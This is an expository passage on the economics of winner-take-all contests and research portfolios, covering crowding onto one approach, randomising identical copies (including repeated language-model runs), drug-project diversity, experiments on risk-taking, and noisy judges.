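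More contestants do not always mean more total effort. Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, study contests decided by both effort and luck. If the cost of effort e is e²/2 and luck follows a normal distribution, going from two contestants to ten raises total effort by a factor of 2.7. But if luck has heavy tails, meaning that extreme results are fairly common, total effort can fall. They conclude that an organiser who wants to maximise total effort should then restrict entry.

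An organiser who keeps only the best entry may instead want more contestants. Suppose an entry's value is effort plus luck, the prize is 0.5, and luck is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x². Going from two contestants to ten cuts each person's effort from 0.40 to 0.04 and roughly halves total effort. But eight more contestants mean eight more chances of an extreme result, so the highest luck among them rises from an average of 2.67 to 5.68, and the expected best entry rises from 3.07 to 5.72.

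Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, make the main argument for open contests, which is that a larger field gives the organiser a more diverse set of solutions, and this can outweigh each solver's lower effort. Korpeoglu (2015) finds that a single prize is best for many distributions of output, though not all. Where a single prize is best, the organiser should let everyone enter if output varies enough or if the organiser can use enough of the entries.

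Variety matters even more when the organiser doesn't know what kind of entry it wants. Ganuza and Hauk describe the 1401 competition for the second doors of the Florence baptistery. The judges thought the two finalists' panels equally good, but preferred Ghiberti's more conservative design to Brunelleschi's because it was easier to understand.

In the model, two firms each choose a conservative or a radical design and then decide how hard to work on it. If the sponsor has an 80 per cent chance of preferring the conservative design and the firms are equally efficient, both choose it. Each firm then expects a profit of 25 per cent of the prize after paying for its effort, while switching to the radical design would give it a decisive advantage only 20 per cent of the time.

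If one firm's costs are 50 per cent higher, its expected profit from competing on the same design falls to 16 per cent of the prize, so it chooses the radical design. A sponsor who cares mainly about the type of design may therefore do better with one strong and one weaker firm than with the two strongest.

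## Whether attempts spread across approaches or crowd onto one

In Ganuza and Hauk's model, two equally efficient firms both choose the design that the sponsor probably prefers. Rivals can also crowd onto one approach when the organiser has no preference and only wants somebody to succeed. The rivals then try too few long shots rather than too many.

In the first section's example, approach A works with probability 0.6 and approach B, independently, with probability 0.3. Attempts that share an approach succeed or fail together. A funder with two attempts therefore tries each approach once and succeeds with probability 0.72.

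Now suppose that two rivals make one attempt each. A success wins a prize of 1, which they split equally if both succeed.

| Choices | First rival expects | Second rival expects | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| First chooses A, second chooses B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The second rival would lose 0.09 by moving from A to B, so both stay on A and the joint chance of success stays at 0.60. If B works with probability b, moving to it is worth 0.7b, of which 0.4b comes from winning alone and 0.3b from sharing the prize. Staying on A is worth 0.3, so the rival moves only if b is greater than about 0.43. A funder already committed to two attempts of equal cost uses B for the second whenever b is above zero, because a second attempt at A adds nothing to the chance of success.

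### What a rival leaves out

Moving to B lowers the second rival's expected winnings by 0.09 but raises the first rival's by 0.21, because the first no longer has to share whenever A works. The second rival receives none of this gain and so ignores it.

In Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin's *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, two firms choose projects along a line. The closer together the projects are, the more correlated their results. Unusual projects, towards the ends of the line, cost more. Society benefits only from the better result, and the firm that produces that result receives its full value. Even though this reward is neither too large nor too small, the firms choose projects that are too similar.

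Suppose approaches A and B each have a 60 per cent chance of success, but B costs more. If two rivals both start on A, one who moves to B raises his expected winnings from 0.30 to 0.42, so he moves only if the extra cost is below 0.12. The same move raises the funder's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.84, so the funder would pay up to 0.24 more for it. If the extra cost is between 0.12 and 0.24, the rivals both stay on A, although B is worth trying for the funder.

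Dasgupta and Maskin were interested in what the sociologist Robert Merton called "multiples", discoveries that several researchers make independently. Multiples alone don't prove that research is too similar, since even a sensible funder would pay for some parallel work and would occasionally get the same discovery twice. They also exclude cases where several teams tried the same approach and failed, which historians rarely record. The argument that research is too similar therefore rests on Dasgupta and Maskin's model, and they called their conclusion tentative.

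### When rivals spread out

Attempts crowd onto one approach only if it is better or cheaper than the others. In Gaba and colleagues' contest, a contestant gained by leaving the common method because the alternative had the same average and spread of results. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, likewise find that neither society nor firms in a patent race prefer correlation between projects for its own sake.

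*The road not taken*, an article in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, finds that fiercer competition increases the variety of projects that firms develop and reduces duplication. It also derives conditions under which competing firms try too few approaches, too many or the right number.

Fiercer competition can increase the variety of approaches by making a shared success worth less compared with succeeding alone. Suppose, in the original example, that two successful rivals undercut each other's prices until each keeps only a quarter of the prize instead of half. Staying on A is then worth 0.15 and moving to B is worth 0.165, so one rival moves.

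The number of rivals matters too. If n rivals all choose A, each expects 0.6/n. One who moves to B expects

0.3 × (0.4 + 0.6/n).

Three rivals still all choose A, but with four, one of them gains by switching to B. With ten, eight choose A and two choose B, and the chance of at least one success is 0.72, the same as the funder's. The waste is now in the number of attempts, because the rivals pay for ten when two would give the same chance.

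### Too much risk or too little

*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* also finds that competing firms often take too much risk. This is compatible with its finding that they choose projects that are too similar, because risk here means how widely each firm's own result varies, while similarity concerns whether firms' results move together. The model assumes that results are independent when it analyzes risk.

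In the paper's example, one firm's result is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 5. Its rival can choose the same distribution or a mean-preserving spread with results from 3 to 6. If the winner receives the value of its result, the wider range raises the rival's expected payoff by 0.28 but society's by only 0.22. The difference is the first firm's loss, because a result near 5 no longer makes it almost certain to win. If the wider range costs an extra 0.25, the rival still chooses it, which leaves society worse off.

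A skewed long shot can reverse this. Suppose one firm is certain to produce about 1, and its rival can either do the same or take a 0.2 chance of producing 5 and otherwise get nothing. Both options average about 1. The long shot raises the rival's expected payoff by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1, and the expected best result by 0.8, from 1 to 1.8. This time the first firm benefits, because it now wins 80 per cent of the time instead of half. If the long shot costs an extra 0.6, the rival avoids it, even though the improvement in the expected best result would exceed the cost.

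With more rivals, the bias reverses again. If nine firms play safe and the tenth considers the same long shot, it gains 0.9 by switching, while society still gains 0.8. The private gain is smaller than society's with fewer than five firms and larger with more than five. This helps explain why long shots are scarce here but gambling is heavy in Seel and Strack's contests, where losses were far worse with ten players than with two.

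Economists who studied patent races in the 1980s disagreed about whether competing firms take too much or too little risk, because they assumed different distributions of invention times. Klette and de Meza (1986), in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, contradicted an earlier paper by Dasgupta and Stiglitz by showing that if the distribution is symmetric, competing firms never take less risk than is best for society and may take more. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee found that the answer depends on how skewed the distribution is and how much people dislike risk. Long shots have skewed distributions by definition, so the symmetric result is a poor guide to them.

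Firms can also crowd onto the same problems. Squintani and a co-author (2021) find that competitive markets put too many resources into the problems with the highest returns and tackle them too soon. In their model, this competition uses up so much of the benefit that all the research is worth no more than if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem anyone solves.

### Copies that cannot communicate

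Rivals crowd onto one approach partly because each wants the prize for himself. Suppose instead that two identical copies of a program share the payoff completely, so a success by either is enough. If they cannot communicate and nothing distinguishes them, any fixed rule sends both to the same approach, and the best fixed rule is to choose A.

They can do better by choosing at random. If each copy chooses A with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

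0.6q² + 0.72 × 2q(1 − q) + 0.3(1 − q)².

This is highest, at 0.627, when q is 7/9, or about 0.78. The copies then split between the approaches 35 per cent of the time, both choose A 60 per cent of the time and both choose B 5 per cent of the time.

A small amount of randomness helps because the copies rarely both switch. If each switches from A to B with a small probability e, exactly one switches with probability close to 2e, which raises the chance of success by 0.12. Both switch with probability e², which lowers it by 0.30, but this is too rare to offset the gain. Too much randomness does harm. If the copies each toss a fair coin, they succeed with probability 0.585, which is worse than always choosing A.

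The argument extends to teams of any size. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, study players who share one payoff and must all follow the same rule because their roles are interchangeable. They prove that if no small change to the common rule would improve the payoff, no change to a single player's behaviour would either, however large.

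The proof reverses the reasoning about small amounts of randomness. If one player could help the team by switching to some action, then everyone could switch to it with a tiny probability. Usually nobody would switch, and occasionally one player would, which would help. Two or more would switch too rarely for any harm to outweigh that gain. The change would therefore improve the common rule, which contradicts the assumption that it could not be improved.

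The theorem covers only changes by one player at a time, so two players who change together may still do better. In the example, if only the first copy changes, to always choosing A, the joint chance stays at 0.627. If the second copy then always chooses B, the chance rises to 0.72. Emmons and colleagues show that, apart from some special cases, whenever the best common rule involves randomising, a small coordinated change that treats the players differently will improve on it.

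They also tested games with randomly drawn payoffs, two to five players and two to five actions per player. The best common rule they found involved randomising in 36 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the game. It never involved randomising in games where the highest payoffs went to players who all did the same thing.

Randomising can make coordination fail too often to be worthwhile. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose one action, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one robot chooses a second action and the other nine choose a third. Any other combination earns nothing. Robots that randomise independently between the second and third actions get the right combination at most 39 per cent of the time, so they earn more on average if they all choose the first.

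Assigning approaches in advance avoids this problem. The owner only has to label the copies and tell the first to use A and the second to use B. The next table shows how much assignment adds as the number of attempts grows. It assumes that rivals can agree on who tries B when one of them would gain from trying it.

| Attempts | Separate rivals | Identical copies at random | Assigned approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
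| 2 | 60% | 62.7% | 72% |
| 3 | 60% | 66.9% | 72% |
| 4 | 72% | 69.4% | 72% |
| 5 | 72% | 70.7% | 72% |
| 10 | 72% | 72.0% | 72% |

Assigning an approach to each attempt is most valuable when there are few attempts per approach. If ten copies are each about equally likely to choose either of two approaches, they are very unlikely to all choose the same one. But if they chose at random among ten approaches, they would leave some untried and duplicate others.

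Repeated runs of a language model with one prompt resemble these copies. Random sampling makes the runs differ, but it doesn't adjust the probability of each approach to give the group its best chance of success. A model that settled on A 95 per cent of the time would succeed in 61.1 per cent of pairs of runs, only slightly better than if it always chose A. A user who knows the possible approaches can instead name a different one in each prompt.

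### Who tries the neglected drug targets

Attempts that use the same approach don't always succeed or fail together, since one team may execute a good idea badly while another succeeds with it. *If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) therefore separates the chance that an approach is viable from the chance that a particular attempt at it works.

In their example, approach A is viable with probability 0.5 and approach B with probability 0.4, and an attempt at a viable approach works half the time. Two attempts at A produce at least one success with probability 0.375, compared with 0.40 for one attempt at each. A firm making both attempts would therefore try each approach once. But if one firm tries A and a separate firm makes the second attempt, the second firm expects 0.1875 of the prize from A and 0.175 from B, so it also tries A.

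Variety helps only a little here because a second attempt at A can succeed where the first failed. If A were certain to be viable, variety would have no benefit, and both attempts should use A. The first section described this case, in which attempts are independent and the best approach for one is the best for all. Scherer's funding rule also assumes independence, so it overstates the value of extra attempts that share an uncertain approach.

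Different approaches can share risks. For example, two drugs with different targets may both depend on the same theory of what causes a disease. In *More Paths or More Contrast?*, Gans and Gius (2026) find conditions under which an innovator should test exactly two sharply contrasting paths. Further paths would partly repeat the same test of whether the shared idea is viable.

Arora and colleagues report that nearly 40 per cent of Alzheimer's drug projects begun between 1998 and 2008 followed the beta-amyloid hypothesis, which blames a protein that builds up in the brain. If the hypothesis is wrong, those projects will fail however well they are run. In 2007 and 2008, eight of the 18 firms that started a single project chose beta-amyloid (44 per cent), compared with two of Pfizer's six projects (33 per cent). This comparison illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because a single project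 changes Pfizer's share by 17 percentage points, more than the 11-point gap.

Their main evidence comes from 49,866 early-stage drug projects that 3,845 firms started between 1996 and 2023. They treat each class of treatment in each year as a separate market, which gives 2,523 markets. Each biological target counts as an approach, and a project counts as a success if it reaches the first phase of human trials. They then ask whether markets where the average firm starts more projects have more varied targets and more successes.

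Markets where each firm starts more projects have more varied targets, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the working paper's introduction, one more project per firm goes with an increase in variety of 3.4 standard deviations. A regression that accounts for the number of firms, targets and projects gives 1.65, and adding controls for newly discovered targets and the age of firms gives 1.38. In a conference version, Arora and colleagues put the figure at 0.76. One more project per firm is also a very large change, since the average firm started only 1.2 projects in a market.

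More varied markets were also more likely to produce at least one success. The increase for each standard deviation of variety is 25.9 percentage points in the working paper's abstract and 20.3 in its introduction. The conference version links one more project per firm to a 26.8-point higher chance of at least one success and a 3.9-point lower average success rate.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect. Their main defence is that other explanations don't fit the whole pattern. For example, if some markets had better scientific opportunities, both the chance of one success and the average success rate should be higher. But this defence is weaker because the lower success rate in markets with more projects per firm disappears once they control for new target discoveries. Projects per firm is also the number of projects divided by the number of firms, and the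 regression that gives 1.65 already controls for both, so its estimate depends on whatever variation those controls leave.

Crowding may also be less common than the Alzheimer's example suggests. The average market had 11.6 projects and 9.8 different targets, so most projects were not sharing a target with another project that year. This is closer to the ten-rival example than to the two-rival one. (Some of the targets could still depend on the same theory of a disease, which would make the projects more alike than this count shows.)

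Among projects started since 2005, 54.9 per cent of those at firms with a single project were the first in a class of treatment to use a target, compared with 45.9 per cent at firms with several projects. Arora and colleagues conclude that firms with one project bring in new approaches, while firms with several add variety by testing known but neglected ones.

*The road not taken* finds that a merger reduces both duplication and the variety of projects developed. The theory does not imply that mergers would increase variety, because it compares a fixed number of projects under different owners, and a merger can change that number.

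### Good ideas that resemble one another

Language models can produce similar ideas even without competition. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas from GPT-4 with ideas people had produced in a product design course. Each idea was for a new product that college students could buy for less than $50, and potential customers rated how likely they were to buy it.

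The model's ideas scored higher on average and were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth. More persuasive wording does not seem to explain the result, because customers' interest barely changed when the researchers had a language model rewrite the human ideas in its own style.

As a group, however, the model's ideas varied much less than the human ideas, as measured by how far apart they were in meaning. Data from three earlier studies of AI and creativity showed the same pattern, with differences ranging from small to very large.

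Similar attempts can still produce a better best result than varied ones if each is more likely to succeed. Two attempts that always succeed or fail together, with a 60 per cent chance, beat two independent attempts with a 30 per cent chance each, which produce at least one success only 51 per cent of the time. With three attempts, the independent ones lead by 66 per cent to 60. Variety therefore becomes more valuable relative to a higher average as the number of attempts grows. The comparison of product ideas does not show how many attempts it takes for variety to matter more, because distance in meaning does not measure whether ideas tend to fail together. Its ratings also measured customers' intentions without requiring them to buy anything.

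Terwiesch and colleagues tested several ways of restoring variety. Newer models' ideas were more varied than older models' but less varied than people's. Pooling ideas from different companies' models helped, as did asking a model to reason in steps or assigning it different personas or design constraints. Having AI propose solutions to needs that people had identified worked particularly well. Developers can also train models for variety, but these methods work with existing models.

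When the researchers raised the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000, the model's ideas covered steadily more of the range and almost reached the human level of coverage. Some regions that people had explored remained hard for the model to reach. Generating extra ideas costs little money, but a company still has to judge them all.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that varied teams of AI agents will make deeper discoveries than a single powerful model. They point to peptic ulcers, which most researchers came to attribute to stomach acid after an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few kept working on the bacterial explanation, which proved correct. The example shows how a field can abandon an approach too early, but it has the same weakness as the success stories about parallel funding. Their case for AI rests on theory and research on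 human groups, and it requires agents that approach problems differently, so several copies of one model would not be enough.

Copies behave alike partly because they all start with the same information. Xu, Zou and colleagues tested this in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026) with five language models on 12 scientific tasks, including gene expression analysis and the design of spacecraft trajectories. Another model, Claude Opus 5, wrote summaries of each task that varied in how much they revealed. The five models proposed methods after reading a summary and saw the full task only when they wrote the code.

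The researchers collected 112 independent proposals for each combination of model, task and summary, and used a language model to group those that expressed the same idea. Giving the models more information made their proposals more alike. That information plays much the same role as the rivals' shared knowledge that A is the better approach.

The paper also compared prompts. The next table shows three of them, with the typical group size calculated from the paper's originality scores. The last column gives the average score of the best 1 per cent of proposals, on a scale where 0 is a task's baseline and 1 is the best result any proposal achieved.

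| Prompt | Typical number of proposals sharing an idea | Score of the best proposals |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' prompt, limited information | 1.2 | 0.571 |
| The researchers' prompt, full information | 1.4 | 0.524 |
| An earlier prompt, "no-domain search" | 6.7 | 0.530 |

The earlier prompt produced far more duplication than the researchers' prompt with full information, but its best proposals scored about the same. Limiting the information raised the top score by 0.047, but the standard errors are between 0.04 and 0.05, so the improvement could be due to chance. On these tasks, the extra variety did not lower the quality of the best proposals and improved it only slightly, if at all. With 112 proposals for each task, even a prompt that produces many duplicates can cover many approaches. Duplication would probably do more harm to someone who can test only two or three proposals.

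## How people behaved when only top ranks paid

Most contest models assume that people care only about their prize and can work out the odds. Researchers have tested these models' predictions on athletes, fund managers, programmers and students in laboratories. People usually take more risk when only the top rank pays, though often less than the models predict. Some also gamble when gambling can only lower their chance of winning.

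### Choosing any gamble

In *Winning ways*, Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment close to the fair-gamble version of Seel and Strack's contest. They put 336 students at Wuhan University in groups of two, four or six. In each round, a student placed 100 markers on scores from 0 to 50, and each marker gave a 1 per cent chance of that score. The average score of a student's markers could not be higher than 9. Students could play safe by putting every marker on 9, or take a risk by putting most on 0 and the rest on high scores. The computer then drew a score for each student and awarded prizes by rank.

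Students could choose almost any gamble but couldn't raise their average score by working harder, so the results reflect risk-taking alone. Each student played 20 rounds with one of seven sets of prizes, and one round counted for money. The table compares the standard deviation of the scores students chose with the theory's prediction.

| Contestants | Prizes, lowest to highest | Predicted | Observed |
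|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10, 370 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 10, 10, 10, 370, 370, 370 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

With four contestants and one large prize, students took about 90 per cent as much risk as predicted. When the same money was split equally among everyone except the last-placed contestant, their risk, measured by standard deviation, was 5.4 lower, about four fifths of the predicted difference.

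Students gambled heavily only when nearly all the money went to the winner. Raising the top prize from 190 to 270 increased the standard deviation by 0.5, which could be due to chance. Raising it to 370 added another 3.3.

Adding two rivals to a pair while keeping one large prize also raised risk-taking, from 6.2 to 9.2. But with six contestants and three large prizes, students took about as much risk as in a pair, although the theory predicts they would take more.

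The scores were also less lopsided than predicted. In the four-player contest with one large prize, half of all scores were predicted to be 4.5 or lower, and about one in 11 to be above 27. Skewness, which measures how far a few high scores stretch the distribution, averaged 0.40 instead of the predicted 1.06. Students seem to have been willing to spread out their scores but reluctant to accept a very low typical score for a small chance of a very high one. An organiser who wanted long shots would therefore get fewer of them than the standard deviation suggests.

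Embrey and colleagues tested Seel and Strack's original stopping contest and also found that people departed from the theory. According to Fang and colleagues, this was partly because people enjoyed playing when money was at stake.

### Paying for effort and for risk

In *Grind or Gamble?*, 237 people competed in fixed groups of three in a Copenhagen laboratory, choosing both how hard to work and how much risk to take. The instructions compared the contest to firing an old cannon. A contestant could move the cannon forward, which made every shot land further away, or lengthen its barrel, which made both very long and very short shots more likely.

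If a contestant spent nothing, their score was equally likely to be anywhere from −50 to 50. Each unit of effort moved the whole range up by 1, and each unit of spread extended it by 1 at both ends. Buying x units of either cost x²/20 Danish kroner, so ten units of spread cost 5 kroner. Every group competed for a total of 360 kroner, divided in four different ways.

| Prizes (kroner) | Predicted effort | Observed effort | Predicted spread | Observed spread |
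|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

With a single prize, contestants bought about half the predicted spread. However, they also bought around 4 units when the theory predicted none. The single prize therefore added only 0.7 to 1.7 units compared with the other schemes, far less than the predicted 10. (Nobody could buy less than zero, so careless choices would show up as extra spread in every row.)

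Some of the spread under the other schemes looks like a mistake. Contestants bought less of it with practice, except under winner-take-all. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking also bought less spread, again except under winner-take-all. More practice might have brought behaviour closer to the theory, since each group played only five rounds of each scheme before voting on which one to play again.

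The single prize didn't make people work significantly harder than two equal prizes did, although the theory predicted much more effort. It also produced the largest differences in effort within a group. Across all four schemes, people who bought more effort also tended to buy more spread (a correlation of 0.29), so an organiser who excluded those who bought the most spread might lose some of the hardest workers.

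Petra Nieken (2010) had run a more direct test of Hvide's argument that contestants take risks to save effort. As *Grind or Gamble?* describes it, pairs of contestants first chose high or low variance and then decided how hard to work. Those who chose high variance worked less, as Hvide predicted. But about half the contestants still didn't choose high variance after 27 rounds, and they adjusted their effort to their own risk but not to their rival's.

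### When gambling can only hurt

In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed a winner-take-all contest in which contestants had no good reason to take risks, unlike those in the contests described so far. Each of 192 students at the University of Stavanger began every round with 100 units of play money and could bet any part of it. A bet paid off 20 per cent of the time, and whoever finished with the most play money won a cash prize. A random draw settled ties.

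The gamble succeeds 20 per cent of the time, as in the earlier sections, but there are two or four contestants instead of ten. If nobody else bets, a contestant in a group of four wins 25 per cent of the time by not betting and 20 per cent by betting. If the other three all bet, a contestant who doesn't bet wins whenever all three bets fail, which happens 51 per cent of the time. Betting nothing is therefore the best choice whatever the rivals do and however much a person likes or dislikes risk.

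Most students bet anyway:

| Contestants | Told the winner's total? | A successful bet paid | Average bet | Rounds with no bet | Rounds betting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 4 times the stake | 17.8 | 63% | 6% |
| 4 | No | 4 times the stake | 36.7 | 28% | 12% |
| 4 | Yes | 4 times the stake | 50.5 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | Yes | 10 times the stake | 52.1 | 18% | 25% |

Participants don't seem to have confused winning play money with winning the contest. If they had, they should have bet much more when the payoff was ten times the stake than when it was four times, but their average bets were almost the same.

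Part of the difference between two and four contestants may come from the cost of a mistake. If nobody else bets, betting lowers a contestant's chance of winning by 30 percentage points in a pair but by only 5 in a group of four. The prize is 50 Norwegian kroner in a pair and 100 in a group of four, so this mistake costs an average of 15 kroner in a pair and 5 in a group of four. But betting more than rivals who also bet costs about 30 kroner in either case, so the cheaper mistake can explain only some of the difference.

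Telling students how much the previous winner had finished with increased the average bet by about 14, probably because a winning total gives a misleading picture of which strategies work. If all four contestants bet, at least one bet succeeds 59 per cent of the time, and everyone then hears about a large total but not about the bets that failed. Students did bet more after a winner had finished with a high total, and were more likely to bet nothing after a winner had finished with exactly 100.

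With practice, some people improved and others got worse. In the group that learned the winner's total and could win four times the stake, the share who bet nothing rose from about 10 per cent in the first round to 34 per cent in the last. But 14 of the 56 students bet something in every round, and their average bet rose from 67 in the first five rounds to 81 in the last five.

Information about rivals can also change whether contests increase risk-taking. *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2016) compared pay by rank with non-competitive pay in a laboratory task that required real work. When people knew nothing about their peers, they took significantly less risk under pay by rank, so paying by rank does not always encourage risk-taking.

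### Trailing or a top-heavy prize

In sport, competitors are experienced and the rewards are large, but when a trailing athlete takes risks, it is hard to tell why. He may do so because the prizes are concentrated at the top, or simply because he dislikes being behind.

Weightlifters announce each weight before they try to lift it, which shows how much risk they choose to take. A heavier weight is riskier because the athlete has more to gain but is more likely to fail. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. They compared the same athlete at different ranks during the same competition, which rules out the explanation that weaker athletes are more reckless.

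An athlete in sixth place announced a weight at least 1.8 kilograms heavier than when leading, a difference of about half the usual increase between attempts. Simpler estimates put the difference at 0.7 to 0.9 kilograms. Athletes further down the ranking took less risk, and from about 17th place they behaved much like leaders. The prizes can explain this decline, because an athlete in 20th place has little chance of a medal even with a very good lift. A dislike of being behind would not explain it by itself.

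The medal boundary gives better evidence. Athletes in third and fourth place are both behind the leader, but only the one in third would win a medal if the competition stopped there. In the most detailed of the simpler estimates, moving from third to fourth raised the announced weight by 0.24 kilograms, compared with 0.10 for moving from second to third and 0.09 for moving from fourth to fifth. The larger increase at fourth place suggests that athletes respond to the prizes as well as to being behind. Moving from first to second raised the weight even more, by 0.40 kilograms, but that increase could reflect either the prizes or being behind, because the leader is the only athlete not trailing.

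These are small gambles. Genakos and Pagliero estimate that each extra kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the athlete in sixth place gives up only about 2 percentage points. Athletes can't choose anything like the extreme gambles in Seel and Strack's contest.

Close rivals may encourage risk even when rank stays the same. *Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) studied professional biathletes, who ski several laps and shoot at targets between them. It measured risk by how fast an athlete skied just before the last round of shooting, since a tired athlete misses more targets. With current rank held constant, athletes skied faster when more rivals were nearby or the gaps were smaller. A survey of the athletes' attitudes to risk made it less likely that differences in boldness explained the pattern. But a skier can go faster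 by sheltering behind others, so a faster lap in a group doesn't always reflect a decision to take more risk.

Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) found that American stock-car drivers crashed more often when the rivals ranked just below them were close enough to overtake them in the standings. Drivers therefore seem to take risks to defend a position as well as to catch up. Crashes are an imperfect measure of risk-taking, though, because a crash can be another driver's fault.

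Not every study finds that trailing competitors take more risk. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* did not find the expected increase in risk-taking by trailing teams among professional teams that started from unequal positions and had clear incentives to win.

### Fund managers who are behind at mid-year

Mutual fund managers compete for investors' money, and the rewards are concentrated at the top even though there is no announced prize. Gürtler and colleagues explain that the better a fund's return is relative to other funds, the more new money each further improvement tends to bring in. A manager near the bottom therefore loses little by falling further and gains a great deal by reaching the top.

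*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) studied 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991 and found that funds doing badly by mid-year increased the volatility of their returns more than funds doing well. *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1997) also found that lagging funds increased their risk.

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, questioned the 1996 finding. Brown and colleagues had measured volatility with monthly returns, but the pattern did not hold up when Busse used daily ones. Even if returns are independent and normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from six monthly returns, half a year's worth, is typically off by about a third. With 125 daily returns, the typical error is about 6 per cent. However, one day's return can be correlated with the next, which distorts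 comparisons between daily and monthly volatility. The fund evidence therefore supports the gambling prediction less strongly than its frequent citation suggests.

*Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) reports an experiment in which 657 finance professionals and 432 students made investment decisions, so risk did not have to be estimated from market returns. Professionals who were behind took more risk when their pay depended on rank, as the theory predicts. They also took more risk when they saw a ranking that had no effect on their pay.

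Students did not respond to the unpaid ranking. *Social motives and risk taking in investment decisions* points out that the rankings were anonymous and private, so the professionals had no reputation to protect in the experiment. They seem to have cared about their rank for its own sake. In real funds, this motive would be mixed with the financial reward for reaching the top, and changing the pay scheme would remove only the financial reward.

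A preference for first place may be fairly common outside finance too. In *Preferences for rank in competition*, Shechter and Hardisty asked more than 3,000 people about hypothetical competitions. People in second place were willing to gamble, while those in second-to-last place preferred to play safe. These answers don't show how much anyone would give up for a real chance of coming first.

### More rivals in software contests

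Software contests are closer to best-of-n than the laboratory contests are, because an organiser uses the best program, whereas nobody used the winning score in the laboratory. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) studied 9,661 software contests in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*. Adding rivals reduced contestants' effort on average but raised the chance of an exceptionally good entry. On highly uncertain problems, the greater chance of an exceptional entry outweighed the loss of effort.

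This supports Terwiesch and Xu's case for open contests, but it isn't direct evidence that programmers took more risk. As in the earlier example of effort and luck, extra entries can improve the best one even if everyone puts in less effort and nobody takes more risk.

A researcher can detect gambling only by seeing contestants choose riskier approaches as more rivals enter. The quality of the best entry isn't enough to show this, although it may be all the organiser needs to know.

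### From people to model runs

The experiments give the clearest evidence that prizes cause risk-taking, because the researchers set the prizes themselves. But most of the contestants were students playing for small sums. Athletes and fund managers had far more experience and more to lose, but they reached their ranks through skill and earlier choices. The software contests measured useful work but gave less information about the risks contestants took.

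These results may also not apply to AI attempts, because people fear losses, get tired and protect their reputations, while a run of a model does none of these by default. In weightlifting, for example, an athlete was at least 10 percentage points more likely to lift the same weight when sixth than when leading. Genakos and Pagliero found that tiredness explained little of this difference and thought the likely reason was pressure at the top. A model that isn't told its rank can't be affected by that pressure.

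An AI system without human limits could gamble more or less than people did. The Wuhan students chose less lopsided scores than the theory predicts, perhaps because they disliked finishing near zero. A system optimized only for rank might lack that aversion and gamble more. But a system that could calculate the odds correctly would never have bet in Eriksen and Kvaløy's contest, where most students did.

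A language model may also imitate human caution or bravado because it has learned from human writing. So even where a model faces the same incentive as a contestant, researchers can't estimate the size of its response from the size of the human one. They would have to measure it by changing the reward for rank and recording which approaches models choose.

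## What happens when the judge picks the wrong winner

Almost every calculation so far has assumed that the judge recognises the best attempt. An exception was Nelson's fighter, where the second prototype no longer paid for itself in money alone if the prototype test was right only 80 per cent of the time. Selecting the top score makes the judge's mistakes matter more, because an attempt that the judge overrates is more likely to come first.

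Suppose the quality of each attempt follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the judge's score equals quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. With ten attempts and a perfect judge, the winner's quality would average 1.54. With the noisy judge, the winner's score averages 2.18, but its quality averages 1.09.

The scores have twice the variance of quality, so the highest of ten scores averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18. Quality and error contribute equally to that variance, so on average half of a high score comes from quality and half from error.

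Ten attempts with the noisy judge are worth slightly more than four with a perfect one. The owner would need about 42 attempts with the noisy judge to match ten with a perfect one. Improving the judge may be cheaper than running more attempts. If the owner scores all ten attempts twice and averages the scores, the winner's expected quality rises to 1.26, about the same gain as from six more attempts. This works only if the errors in the two scores are independent, so rescoring with a program that repeats the same mistake doesn't help.

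### The optimizer's curse

The noisy judge's errors average zero across all attempts, so the winner's score is too high only because the owner selected it for being high. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by that amount on average.

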